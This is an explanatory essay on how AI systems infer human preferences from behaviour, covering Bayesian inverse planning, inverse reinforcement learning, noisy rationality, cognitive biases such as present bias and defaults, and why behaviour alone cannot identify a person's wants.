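# Inferring what people want from what they do: bias, context and ambiguous intent as a problem for AI

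## How an AI system infers wants from behaviour

Preference inference is the task of working out what people want from what they do. A music service does it when it uses the songs a listener has skipped to choose the next one. A coding assistant does it when it decides how much of a program to change in response to a one-line request. AI developers need such methods because people rarely state their aims in full to a machine, and mostly could not if they tried. The methods draw on economics, where researchers have estimated preferences from choices for half a century, and on psychology, where researchers study how people infer one another's goals.

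A woman tells the assistant in her grocery app, "Add some snacks to my order." Forty bags of crisps would satisfy the literal instruction, but her immediate want is for four or five things she likes, at about the price she usually pays. Her goal is to get through long afternoons at her desk without going hungry. Her reflective preference, the one she would hold after informed thought, may be to eat less sugar, or she may have already thought about it and want the chocolate. Her intent is what she is trying to bring about with the request, including conditions she leaves unsaid, such as no nuts because a colleague is allergic. The request is underspecified, meaning that it fits several outcomes and she would accept only some of them.

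*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several possible targets for an AI system and finds a fault in each. An assistant could follow instructions literally, but its user might then get a harmful result he had asked for, like King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow the intention behind the instructions, but intentions can rest on false information. It could follow a person's revealed preferences, which are the ones shown by her behaviour rather than her stated opinions, but people sometimes choose what harms them. Or it could follow the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. These avoid many of the errors, but nobody can observe them directly, so someone has to apply a correction to her actual choices.

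AI companies have written some of these levels into the documents that guide their models. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith set out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata". A user who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from. One who asks for help with a single bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices, though not necessarily fix them. The same user probably also expects the code to stay in the same programming language, without thinking to say so. Askell and Carlsmith apply the reflective level to reliance on the model, which they accept where the person "would endorse" it on reflection. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise refers to the "letter and spirit" of instructions, and covers tasks where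 the model has to fill in missing details while controlling side effects.

People's choices are easier to observe than their interests and values, which matter more to them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person's click on a link may neither benefit her nor reflect her values. Efforts to align AI systems, including language models, still rely heavily on what people's choices suggest they want.

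### From wants to behaviour, and back

Four terms make the inference precise. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it, such as 2 for chocolate and 1 for fruit. A policy describes what the person does in every situation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) defines it as the probability of each available action in each state of the world. For example, the shopper's policy might include choosing chocolate 73 per cent of the time and fruit 27 per cent of the time in mid-afternoon. The planner is whatever process inside her turns the reward function into the policy, including her habits and biases. A flawless planner with these rewards would pick chocolate every time. The human model is the AI system's assumption about how her wants produce her behaviour.

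The system infers wants from a handful of choices, which are a small sample of the policy, and from the model of humans its designers gave it. It does not observe the reward function or the planner.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes two kinds of model. A forward model predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires. For example, it predicts that someone who wants a burger and believes there is a burger joint down the street will walk down the street. An inverse model infers the belief and the desire from the walk. It needs a forward model to do this, because a walk is evidence of hunger only if hungry people tend to walk towards food.

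Researchers disagree about whether a reward function can capture everything a person cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those things but a poor final target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) accepts that a reward function may be an awkward way to express a norm, but argues that it can still encode any desired behaviour if the reward can depend on more than the present state.

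Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, turns a forward model into an inverse one:

P(want | behaviour, context) ∝ P(behaviour | want, context) × P(want | context)

The left side is the probability that she has a certain want, given what she did and where she did it. The first factor on the right is the forward model's estimate of how likely that behaviour would be if she had that want. The last factor is the prior, the probability of the want before she did anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system computes the product for every candidate want, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

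### Inverse planning in people

Psychologists have evidence that people infer each other's goals in a similar way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants short animations of an "alien", a moving dot, crossing a small maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. A computer model also estimated how likely each goal was, using Bayes' rule and assuming that the alien usually, though not always, takes an efficient path.

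One comparison shows the role of context in the formula. The alien walks around the end of a wall. When the wall is solid, this detour is on the shortest route to both goal A and goal B, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely. When the wall has a gap, an alien heading for B would have gone straight through it, so the same path made B a much less likely goal.

Across 99 animations, the best version of the model correlated 0.97 with people's average ratings, only slightly better than the 0.96 for a crude rule that the goal is whatever the alien last moved towards. The two differed in trials where the last few steps were ambiguous but the whole path was not. In those trials people used the whole path, as the model did, and the crude rule failed. In a second experiment, 16 participants saw a complete path and then judged the alien's goal at earlier points on it. The gap was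 slightly wider, with correlations of 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

In a third experiment, twenty-three people saw an alien reach its goal by one or more routes, some of which detoured through the same spot, and then predicted its path from a new starting point. The model that had performed best in the first two experiments assumed that aliens occasionally change goals, and it scored only 0.54 here. A version that allowed stopovers on the way to a fixed goal scored 0.96. People's judgements therefore fit Bayes' rule well in each experiment, but only after the researchers had found the right list of possible goals, which changed with the task. The models also assumed that the alien could see the whole maze and had no false beliefs about it, which is often untrue of people in ordinary life.

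The stopover experiment also shows why the prior is needed. Baker and colleagues note that any behaviour fits infinitely many goals, and that a complicated enough goal can fit a path perfectly. A bend in someone's walk home could always be explained by an unseen errand. The prior gives complicated goals a lower starting probability, so one small bend counts as noise. If the person makes the same bend every evening, whichever direction they come from, a stop at the shop becomes the better explanation.

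### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists call their version of the problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. This works well when somebody can write the reward down, as in chess, where a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Nobody has such a formula for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, examples that Rawat and Rust take from work by Christiano and colleagues. The inverse method estimates the reward from the behaviour of people who already do the task, and a system can then train on the estimate.

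Copying what people do is simpler than inferring what they want, and it works as long as the situation stays the same. A reward function is worth the extra work because it also predicts what a person would want in a new situation. The largest published use that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The function captures how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

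The level of wanting that an inference method recovers depends on how it models the human. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* groups standard inverse reinforcement learning with revealed preferences, because it takes behaviour more or less at face value as evidence of what people want. Methods that try to correct for cognitive biases aim for something closer to people's reflective preferences.

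In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares a language model's outputs and picks the better one, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those picks. This is the same kind of inference as learning what someone prefers from their choice between two snacks, except that the choice is between two answers. Ho and Griffiths point to a general framework, reward-rational learning, that treats demonstrations, feedback and examples each as evidence of what the person prefers.

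### Noisy rationality

All of these methods need a number for P(behaviour | want, context), and most get it from one formula:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, is the assumption that people choose better options more often but make random errors. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably their choices follow reward. At β = 0 a person picks at random, and as β grows they come to pick the best option almost every time. Only differences in reward matter, so adding 10 to the reward of every option doesn't change the probabilities. When a choice has later consequences, as in a maze or a drive across town, the model uses the total expected reward from that action onward instead of the immediate reward.

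McFadden brought the formula into economics in 1973 for single choices, and Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In the economists' version, the person always picks what is best for her rather than making errors, but the observer can't see everything that makes it best, such as how fresh the apples looked that day. If these unseen factors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer's probabilities take exactly this form. So when a chocolate lover picks fruit, the formula gives the same probability whether she made a mistake or had a good reason that nobody recorded.

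It has also become the usual choice in models of goal inference. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from situations described in words, uses it too, but notes that it accounts only for unsystematic errors, though many human errors are systematic.

Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses about the shopper. Under H1, chocolate has a reward of 2 and fruit has a reward of 1. Under H2, the rewards are reversed. Each hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, and β = 1. The shopper picks chocolate.

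If H1 is true, the probability of that choice is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or 7.39 / 10.11, which is 0.73. If H2 is true, it is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(2)), which is 0.27. Multiplying each probability by the prior for its hypothesis gives 0.365 and 0.135. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives H1 a probability of 0.73.

Each further choice of chocolate multiplies the odds in favour of H1 by 0.73 / 0.27, or about 2.72. The probability of H1 is 0.88 after two chocolate choices, 0.95 after three and 0.993 after five, when the odds are about 148 to 1. If one of the five choices had been fruit, it would have cancelled out one of the chocolate choices, and the probability of H1 would be 0.95.

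Five snack choices seem to make H1 nearly certain, but that result depends on the model of how she chooses. If β is 0.1, so that she chooses nearly at random, the same five choices raise the probability of H1 only to 0.62. If she picked chocolate once and then tapped "repeat last order" four times without looking, the five choices provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of H1 should be 0.73.

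The system cannot observe β directly, and the value that fits best depends on the rest of the model. In the first maze experiment of Baker and colleagues, the model that allowed changes of goal matched people's judgements best at β = 2.0. The model that allowed only one fixed goal did so at β = 0.5, because it had to treat every detour as noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the general point that finding the right reward function depends on modelling the human correctly. The figure of 0.993 compares H1 with H2 under a single assumption about how this woman turns wants into choices, and if that assumption is wrong, the assistant cannot rely on the figure to infer what she wants.

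## Why people's behaviour departs from what they want

The assistant reached odds of 148 to 1 in favour of chocolate by assuming that the shopper's choices follow her wants apart from random slips. Random slips do little harm because they cancel out over enough choices. But psychologists and economists have found many departures that push people in one direction, and more data does not remove those. Such a departure from a stated standard of judgement or choice is called a cognitive bias.

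Behaviour can depart from what a person wants at different points between wanting and acting. A shopper may have a false belief about what an option will give her, or never notice the option she would like best. She may see all the options but give extra weight to the one she can have now. She may accept whatever is already ticked on the order form. Or she may have no settled ranking of the options until somebody asks her for one.

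### False beliefs and missed options

A false belief can lead even someone who reasons perfectly to act in a way that doesn't get them what they want. A man who wants a burger might walk to a restaurant that closed last week because he thinks it is still open. An observer who knows it has closed, and assumes that he does too, will have to come up with some other reason for the walk.

People also have false beliefs about their own future wants, which are harder for an observer to check. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam a free snack, for delivery at a stated time a week later. The snacks were either healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). Some employees ordered just after lunch and others in the late afternoon, when most would be hungry. The researchers also varied the delivery time.

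Among people whose snack would arrive after lunch, 26 per cent ordered an unhealthy one if they had just eaten, and 44 per cent did so if they ordered in the hungry late afternoon. For snacks that would arrive in the late afternoon, the figures were 56 and 78 per cent. So people did allow for how hungry they would be in a week, but they also let today's hunger into a decision it had no bearing on. (The researchers used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger and did not measure it directly.)

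Limited attention can also make people's behaviour depart from what they want, because they can't choose or act on something they haven't noticed. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from radiology, where errors may be up to 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start. In one experiment it describes, researchers put a picture of a gorilla on the last of a set of x-rays, and a large share of the radiologists did not see it, though presumably none of them wanted to miss things.

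People searching the web are similarly more likely to click on results near the top of the list, even when a lower one would answer their question better, because they tend to stop once something looks good enough. Limited planning also distorts people's choices. Much of the value of trying a new café comes from later visits if it turns out to be good, and people tend to do too little of this kind of exploring. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, their past choices then understate how much they like variety.

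### Present bias

Present bias is extra weight on immediate rewards, which makes choices for now differ from choices for later. Read and van Leeuwen use a formula that Phelps and Pollack proposed in 1968:

U = u₀ + b × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + … + δᵀu_T)

Here u₀ is the enjoyment a person gets now, u₁ is what she gets in the next period, and so on. The discount factor δ, which is at most 1, shrinks rewards more with each period of delay. The present-bias factor b, also at most 1, shrinks all later rewards by the same additional proportion. If b = 1, there is no present bias.

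In their worked example, a healthy snack gives 25 units of enjoyment in the period when a person receives it and 200 in the next, while an unhealthy snack gives 100 in each. They set b at 0.5 and δ at 1. If the person can eat straight away, she values the healthy snack at 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 and the unhealthy one at 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150, so she takes the unhealthy one. If both snacks arrive one period later, b applies to all of the enjoyment. She then values the healthy snack at 0.5 × 225 = 112.5 and the unhealthy one at 0.5 × 200 = 100, so she orders the healthy one, even though she enjoys each snack as much as in the first case.

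The second half of the Amsterdam study tested this. A week after taking the orders, the researchers asked each person which snack they wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier choice. Of the 99 people who had ordered a healthy snack, about 70 now took an unhealthy one. Of the 101 who had ordered an unhealthy snack, about five switched the other way. If people had fixed rewards and made only random errors, as noisy rationality assumes, the two kinds of switch would have been about equally common, whatever the value of β.

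Failing to predict how hungry they would be doesn't fully explain why people switched snacks. In two of the four groups, people ordered and received the snack at the same time of day, so they only had to consult their present appetite. Among those who had ordered fruit, 82 per cent changed their minds in the group that was hungry both times, though that was only 11 people, and 62 per cent of 37 did so in the group that had eaten both times. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is, but are willing to demand self-control only from their future selves.

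Many researchers had reported reversals of this kind before, but the size of the effect in this study is less certain to apply to other decisions, because it comes from choices of free snacks in one city. The data also don't show whether the fruit or the chocolate was closer to what people really wanted.

### Frames and defaults

A frame is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as its wording or a default, that leaves the outcomes unchanged. The best-known evidence comes from American workplace pensions called 401(k) plans. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its enrolment rules on 1 April 1998. Until then, employees had to sign up to join the plan. From then on, the company automatically enrolled new employees at 3 per cent of their pay unless they opted out.

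Among employees who had been in the job for 3 to 15 months, 37 per cent belonged to the plan under the old rule and 86 per cent under the new one. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period on the same day, which might have explained some of the rise. Madrian and Shea therefore compared two groups of earlier recruits, only one of which had benefited from that change, and found almost identical participation, at 48.7 and 49.4 per cent.

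The default also changed how much people saved. Of the automatically enrolled members, 76 per cent were contributing exactly 3 per cent, a rate that only about one in ten earlier members had picked. Some of these people would not have joined under the old rule. But Madrian and Shea calculated that if the default had affected only those people, 53 per cent of all new employees would have been contributing 3 per cent. The actual figure was 65 per cent. The extra 12 per cent of new employees would probably have joined anyway and chosen a different rate. Most earlier members had chosen 6 per cent or more.

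In the comparison group, which was not automatically enrolled, pension participation ranged from 13 per cent in the lowest pay group to 68 per cent in the highest. An observer inferring preferences from these figures would have wrongly concluded that low-paid staff didn't want a pension. Under automatic enrolment, participation ranged from 80 to 95 per cent.

Staying with a default is less clearly a mistake. Madrian and Shea think that some employees were putting off the decision, while others took the 3 per cent rate as advice from the company, in which case the default worked by changing what they believed. The economist Choukhmane finds that an opt-out cost of about $250 is enough to explain why people keep the default, because a worker who contributes nothing now can make up for it by contributing more later. On that account, waiting may be sensible.

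Studies have repeatedly found that automatic enrolment raises participation, but researchers dispute its effect on long-run saving. In *Smaller than We Thought*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly contribution increases, or both, comparing 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 per cent of income, and automatic increases added 0.2 per cent. Employees who had to sign up themselves caught up over time, and many people left their jobs early and cashed out their savings. In a wider group of 21 plans, only 43 per cent of employees accepted the first automatic increase. Choi and colleagues warn that a larger sample of firms could give a different estimate. Still, the enrolment form seems to have strongly affected what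 people did in their first year, with much less influence on how much they eventually saved.

### Preferences that form during the choice

In the cases so far, a person has a preference and something distorts how they act on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found a more difficult case, in which people give opposite answers when asked about the same preference in two reasonable ways.

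One bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Over many plays the two are worth almost the same, an average of $3.95 and $3.94 a play. Researchers showed 173 male students pairs like this and asked which bet they would rather play. About an hour later, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play it.

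If the students' choices and prices had come from one underlying ranking, they would have put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. Instead, 127 of them (73 per cent) asked more money for the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safer bet, was rare, and 144 students never did it. The students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

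Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win, such as $16, and adjust it downwards by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the chance of winning matters more to them. When the researchers asked another group of students what they would pay to play each bet, those students did not overprice the long shots, and their prices contradicted their choices less often.

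Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people, seven of them professional dealers, completed games with their own money. They chose the safer of two good bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81 per cent) they put a higher price on the other bet. They may have asked high prices because they wanted to keep the bets and play them. To test this, the researchers had included bets that lose money on average, for which a wish to keep playing would push prices the other way. The predicted reversal appeared in 85 of 112 cases with these bets.

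The finding holds for students and gamblers, and for imaginary and real money. It is a bigger problem for inferring preferences than a bias with a known direction, because it isn't obvious which answer needs correcting. Researchers disagree about whether people in such cases had any prior preference to recover.

### Pressure, habit, options and other people

Other causes, such as time pressure, lie mostly in the situation. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment with a simplified recommender system, in which people seemed to show more bias against those outside their own group when they were rushed.

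Habit is another reason people's behaviour departs from what they want. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, in *Human bias in algorithm design*, cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the users spent 22 per cent less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habitual. Smoking is a more familiar example, since most smokers want to quit.

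The available options limit what a choice can reveal. If few people in a town have bought an electric car, they may not want one, or the local dealer may not stock any. Recommender systems make the problem worse because they have the most data on popular things and so keep suggesting them. Morewedge and colleagues joke that, without a lot of engineering, these systems would recommend Harry Potter to people reading a French cookbook.

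Social expectation can be hard to notice, even for a researcher looking for it. Someone might read the sports pages mainly to have something to talk about with friends. In the Amsterdam study, many people felt they ought to take the snack they had ordered, and the researchers had to remind them they could have any snack they liked. Without that reminder, more of them might have stuck with the fruit, and present bias would have looked weaker than it was.

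### Reading character into the act

Observers tend to underrate the reasons people's behaviour departs from what they want. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Depending on the version, the exam question told the writer to defend Cuba, told them to criticise it, or let them pick a side. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude to Castro on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly for).

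Readers of essays for or against Castro estimated how pro-Castro each writer was, with higher scores meaning more pro-Castro. When writers had chosen their side freely, readers put the pro-Castro writer at 59.6 and the anti-Castro writer at 17.4. When the instructor had assigned the side, the estimates were 44.1 and 22.9. Readers made some allowance for the assignment, as the gap fell from 42 points to 21, but they still took the essay as a sign of what the writer believed. Psychologists call this correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error.

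Jones and Harris were cautious about the result. Some readers might have missed the instruction or disbelieved the cover story, and only ten people read the assigned pro-Castro essay. However, the tendency reappeared in their follow-up experiments and in a much larger later project, which repeated 28 psychological findings in more than 60 laboratories, with a median of 7,021 participants per finding. Only 14 findings held up, including correspondence bias (Medical Xpress, 2018).

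Whether it deserves to be called a bias is another matter. An assigned essay says nothing about its writer only if people with every opinion would have written the same thing. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, drops that assumption and supposes that a writer under pressure compromises. On average, the position of the essay is then

(1 − s) × own attitude + s × assigned position

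where s is the strength of the pressure, from 0 for none to 1 for irresistible. Take a scale from −4 to 4, and suppose s = 0.5 and the instructor asks for an essay at +2. A writer whose own attitude is −2 will produce a neutral essay on average, while one who is already at +2 will produce an essay at +2. A reader holding an essay at +2 is therefore right to lean towards the second writer.

In new data from 127 students, readers' average estimates were −0.56 for the anti essay and 1.16 for the pro essay. The model's estimates were close, at −0.50 and 1.21, though Jennings tried several values of s and reports the fit for s = 0.75. In a related argument, Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) hold in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* that the readers appear to be wrong only if the benchmark assumes that situations and dispositions determine behaviour with certainty.

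But an inference can be consistent and still inaccurate. Jennings notes that when people actually write essays under instruction, readers' estimates of the writers' beliefs are closer to the essay than to what the writers report believing. *On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports three studies in which people still showed the bias when they knew exactly what the situation was and how it affected behaviour, so that avoiding the bias could be as easy as subtraction. It seems fair to conclude that an act under pressure is some evidence about the person, but that people usually give it too much weight.

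*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes how a reader can take an unclear or incomplete message as a sign of carelessness or hostility. For example, a curt request to a coding assistant might come from an impatient person, or from a patient one typing on a phone.

### The inversion problem

Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "inversion problem" for any task where the goal is to learn someone's mental state from data that record only behaviour. Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry, which tracks what its owner eats and orders food to match. It keeps milk in stock and sometimes finds new foods that the owner likes. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has limited how many they eat by buying only a few small bags. Because the bags empty quickly, the pantry orders more of them, then larger ones. Soon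 the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to.

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the manufacturer only wants the owner to be happy with the pantry in the long run, so greed does not explain the problem. Bad prediction does not explain it either, because the pantry correctly predicts that the owner will finish the bag. More data would improve that prediction without showing whether the owner was glad to have finished the bag.

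The Amsterdam snacks are a real example of this. A system that recorded only what people took on the day would have found about 83 per cent unhealthy choices, while one that recorded only what they ordered in advance would have found about 50 per cent. Each system could learn to predict its own kind of choice perfectly, and the two would still infer different preferences for the same 200 people.

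Kleinberg and colleagues compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's sonar records how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert that time into a distance only because physicists know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Inferring what people want from what they do similarly requires a forward model of how wants become behaviour, and there is a proof that this model cannot be derived from behaviour alone.

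Experts' decisions raise the same difficulty. Developers usually train a system that reads x-rays on radiologists' past diagnoses, although they want the radiologists' best judgement. The system therefore learns from diagnoses made by tired radiologists as well as rested ones. Kleinberg and colleagues knew of no such system that corrected for fatigue, and as far as they knew, developers typically didn't record how long the radiologist had been working.

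Kleinberg and colleagues also report an audit of Facebook. The news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the auditors allowed for how interesting users found the posts. When asked directly, users valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions did not show the same pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is because people scroll through a feed almost automatically but stop to think before adding a friend. The laboratory result on time pressure supports this explanation, although the two features differ in more than speed.

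Morewedge and colleagues, four of whom wrote *The Inversion Problem*, extend the argument to recommendation algorithms in general. They argue that designers wrongly treat revealed preferences as "normative preferences", meaning what users would rationally prefer. Netflix users, for instance, tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow shows that the algorithm recommends. Pension defaults can mislead an algorithm in the same way. It would infer that people like to save if it learned only from workers whose contributions come out of future pay rises, and the opposite if it learned only from workers whose contributions reduce their present income. In either case it would have no comparison group, so it couldn't detect that the arrangement had affected whether people saved.

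Asking people what they want helps, but Morewedge and colleagues don't think it can replace watching what they do, because people often can't explain their own preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that deliberate choices aren't always better, since a practised, automatic response can beat a considered one in a predictable environment. They also accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, and settle for defining a preference as what a person would choose more deliberately and consciously. Under that definition, the pantry's owner prefers to eat fewer Doritos, even while eating them. This is a normative assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and the pantry could not have learned it from the owner's eating alone.

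## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

The smart pantry could resolve some ambiguities about what its owner wants by watching the owner for longer and in more situations. Others would remain however much data anyone collected, and computer scientists then call the person's reward function unidentifiable. How much the extra watching helps depends on whether the observer already knows how the person makes mistakes.

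### When nobody makes mistakes

Even when someone always picks what she wants most, many different reward functions fit her choices. Ng and Russell, who introduced the method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call this "degeneracy" and suggest rules of thumb for picking one function. Rawat and Rust point out that economists face the same problem when they estimate preferences from choices.

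Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that some of these ambiguities are harmless and that an experimenter can remove others. Suppose four snacks have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for someone. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would lead her to the same choices in every possible environment, because only the scale and the zero point have changed. In general, R and αR + c describe the same preferences for any positive α and any c. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and an assistant can use whichever version is convenient.

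Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, because every action is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. No experiment can therefore rule this explanation out. Amin and Singh set it aside by requiring their method to work only for people who do care about something.

Experimental unidentifiability, their other main category, arises when a person's surroundings have never forced a choice that would reveal their preferences. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little and pass through y whenever that adds no extra steps. Moving the walls can distinguish the two explanations. One new layout reveals that y is rewarding. In another, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how rewarding y is.

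If the experimenter could set up any environment, a short procedure would recover every reward. The experimenter first offers outcomes in pairs to find the best and the worst, then offers each remaining outcome for certain against a gamble between those two. Say chocolate is the shopper's favourite snack and celery her least favourite. If she chooses fruit over an even chance of chocolate or celery, fruit lies in the upper half of her range, and the next gamble gives chocolate better odds. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty for all the outcomes at once, so seven rounds place every reward to within 1 per cent of the range. With 64 outcomes, finding the best and the worst takes at most 12 more rounds.

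Nobody has that much control over another person's surroundings, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only move walls in a maze. One square in a hundred was worth 10 points, five in a hundred were worth 1 point, and the rest were worth nothing. They tried more than a thousand ways of inferring the rewards from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 points on the square it estimated least accurately.

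*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for noisily rational people. An observer can resolve the ambiguity by seeing how people with the same rewards choose in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors.

Recent work tries to choose those environments well, since demonstrations by skilled people are expensive. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that cycles through the available environments at least once, then requests demonstrations where they are expected to be most informative. It learned equally useful rewards with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that competing methods needed. In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to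 match what took 100 when the mazes were used in rotation. This version often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that she values the other squares equally. *CRED* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons, by designing environments that make a person's choice between two robot movements more informative.

However, these guarantees depend on knowing how the expert turns wants into choices. Villin and colleagues assume noisy rationality with a known β, and a wrong value adds further error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows how much this assumption affects what an observer can infer. If the observer knows only that a learner's average losses shrink to zero over time, the observer can find out which action is best but not by how much. If the learner settles into noisy rationality, the observer can also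 recover the sizes of the rewards, because people make errors that lose a lot of reward less often than errors that lose a little.

Random mistakes are useful evidence if the observer knows how the person makes them. Suppose a shopper picks chocolate over fruit 73 per cent of the time. If β, which measures how consistently the shopper chooses the preferred option, is 1, the shopper values chocolate 1 point more than fruit. If β is 0.5, the difference is 2 points.

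### Any want fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an AI system that must split a person's policy into a planner and a reward function without any information about how she makes mistakes. The system has her full policy and an exact description of how her environment works, so watching her would add nothing.

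They write the planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if

p(R) = π

or in words, if a person with those wants and that way of choosing would do exactly what this person does.

The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π is enough to prove this. A complete record of someone's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even one under which she dislikes everything she has ever chosen.

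Bayes' rule shows where the missing information would have to go. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is a sum over all the planners she might have:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The last factor is the probability of each planner before anyone has seen her act, and it cannot come from her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

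A bound from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues implies that an assistant can't get around this problem by finding a course of action that serves her tolerably well whatever her reward function is. Regret is the reward she would have got from the best possible course of action, minus the reward she actually gets. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

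A case with two snacks shows where the half comes from. Let each snack's reward lie somewhere between −1 and 1. The assistant's regret is highest, at 2, when it sends a snack worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If it always sends chocolate, its regret can be 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whether she loves chocolate and hates fruit or the reverse. No strategy can guarantee less than 1, half the maximum. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a closely related result. If two possible worlds would leave the same archive of a person's life but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the archive will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the archive is.

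### Five explanations of one shopper

Suppose the shopper can choose either fruit or chocolate. She chooses fruit when she orders a week ahead and chocolate when the snack is in front of her, as many people did in the Amsterdam study. Each row of this table pairs a planner with a reward function, and every pair produces exactly this behaviour.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What an assistant maximising that reward would send |
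|---|---|---|
| Picks the better snack in advance, gives in to chocolate on the spot | Fruit 1, chocolate 0 | Fruit both times |
| Orders fruit and takes chocolate whatever the rewards are (indifferent planner) | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward (greedy planner) | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Fruit in advance, chocolate on the spot |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward (anti-greedy planner) | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for the alternative | Chocolate in advance, fruit on the spot |
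| Picks the worse snack in advance, gives in to chocolate on the spot | Fruit −1, chocolate 0 | Chocolate both times |

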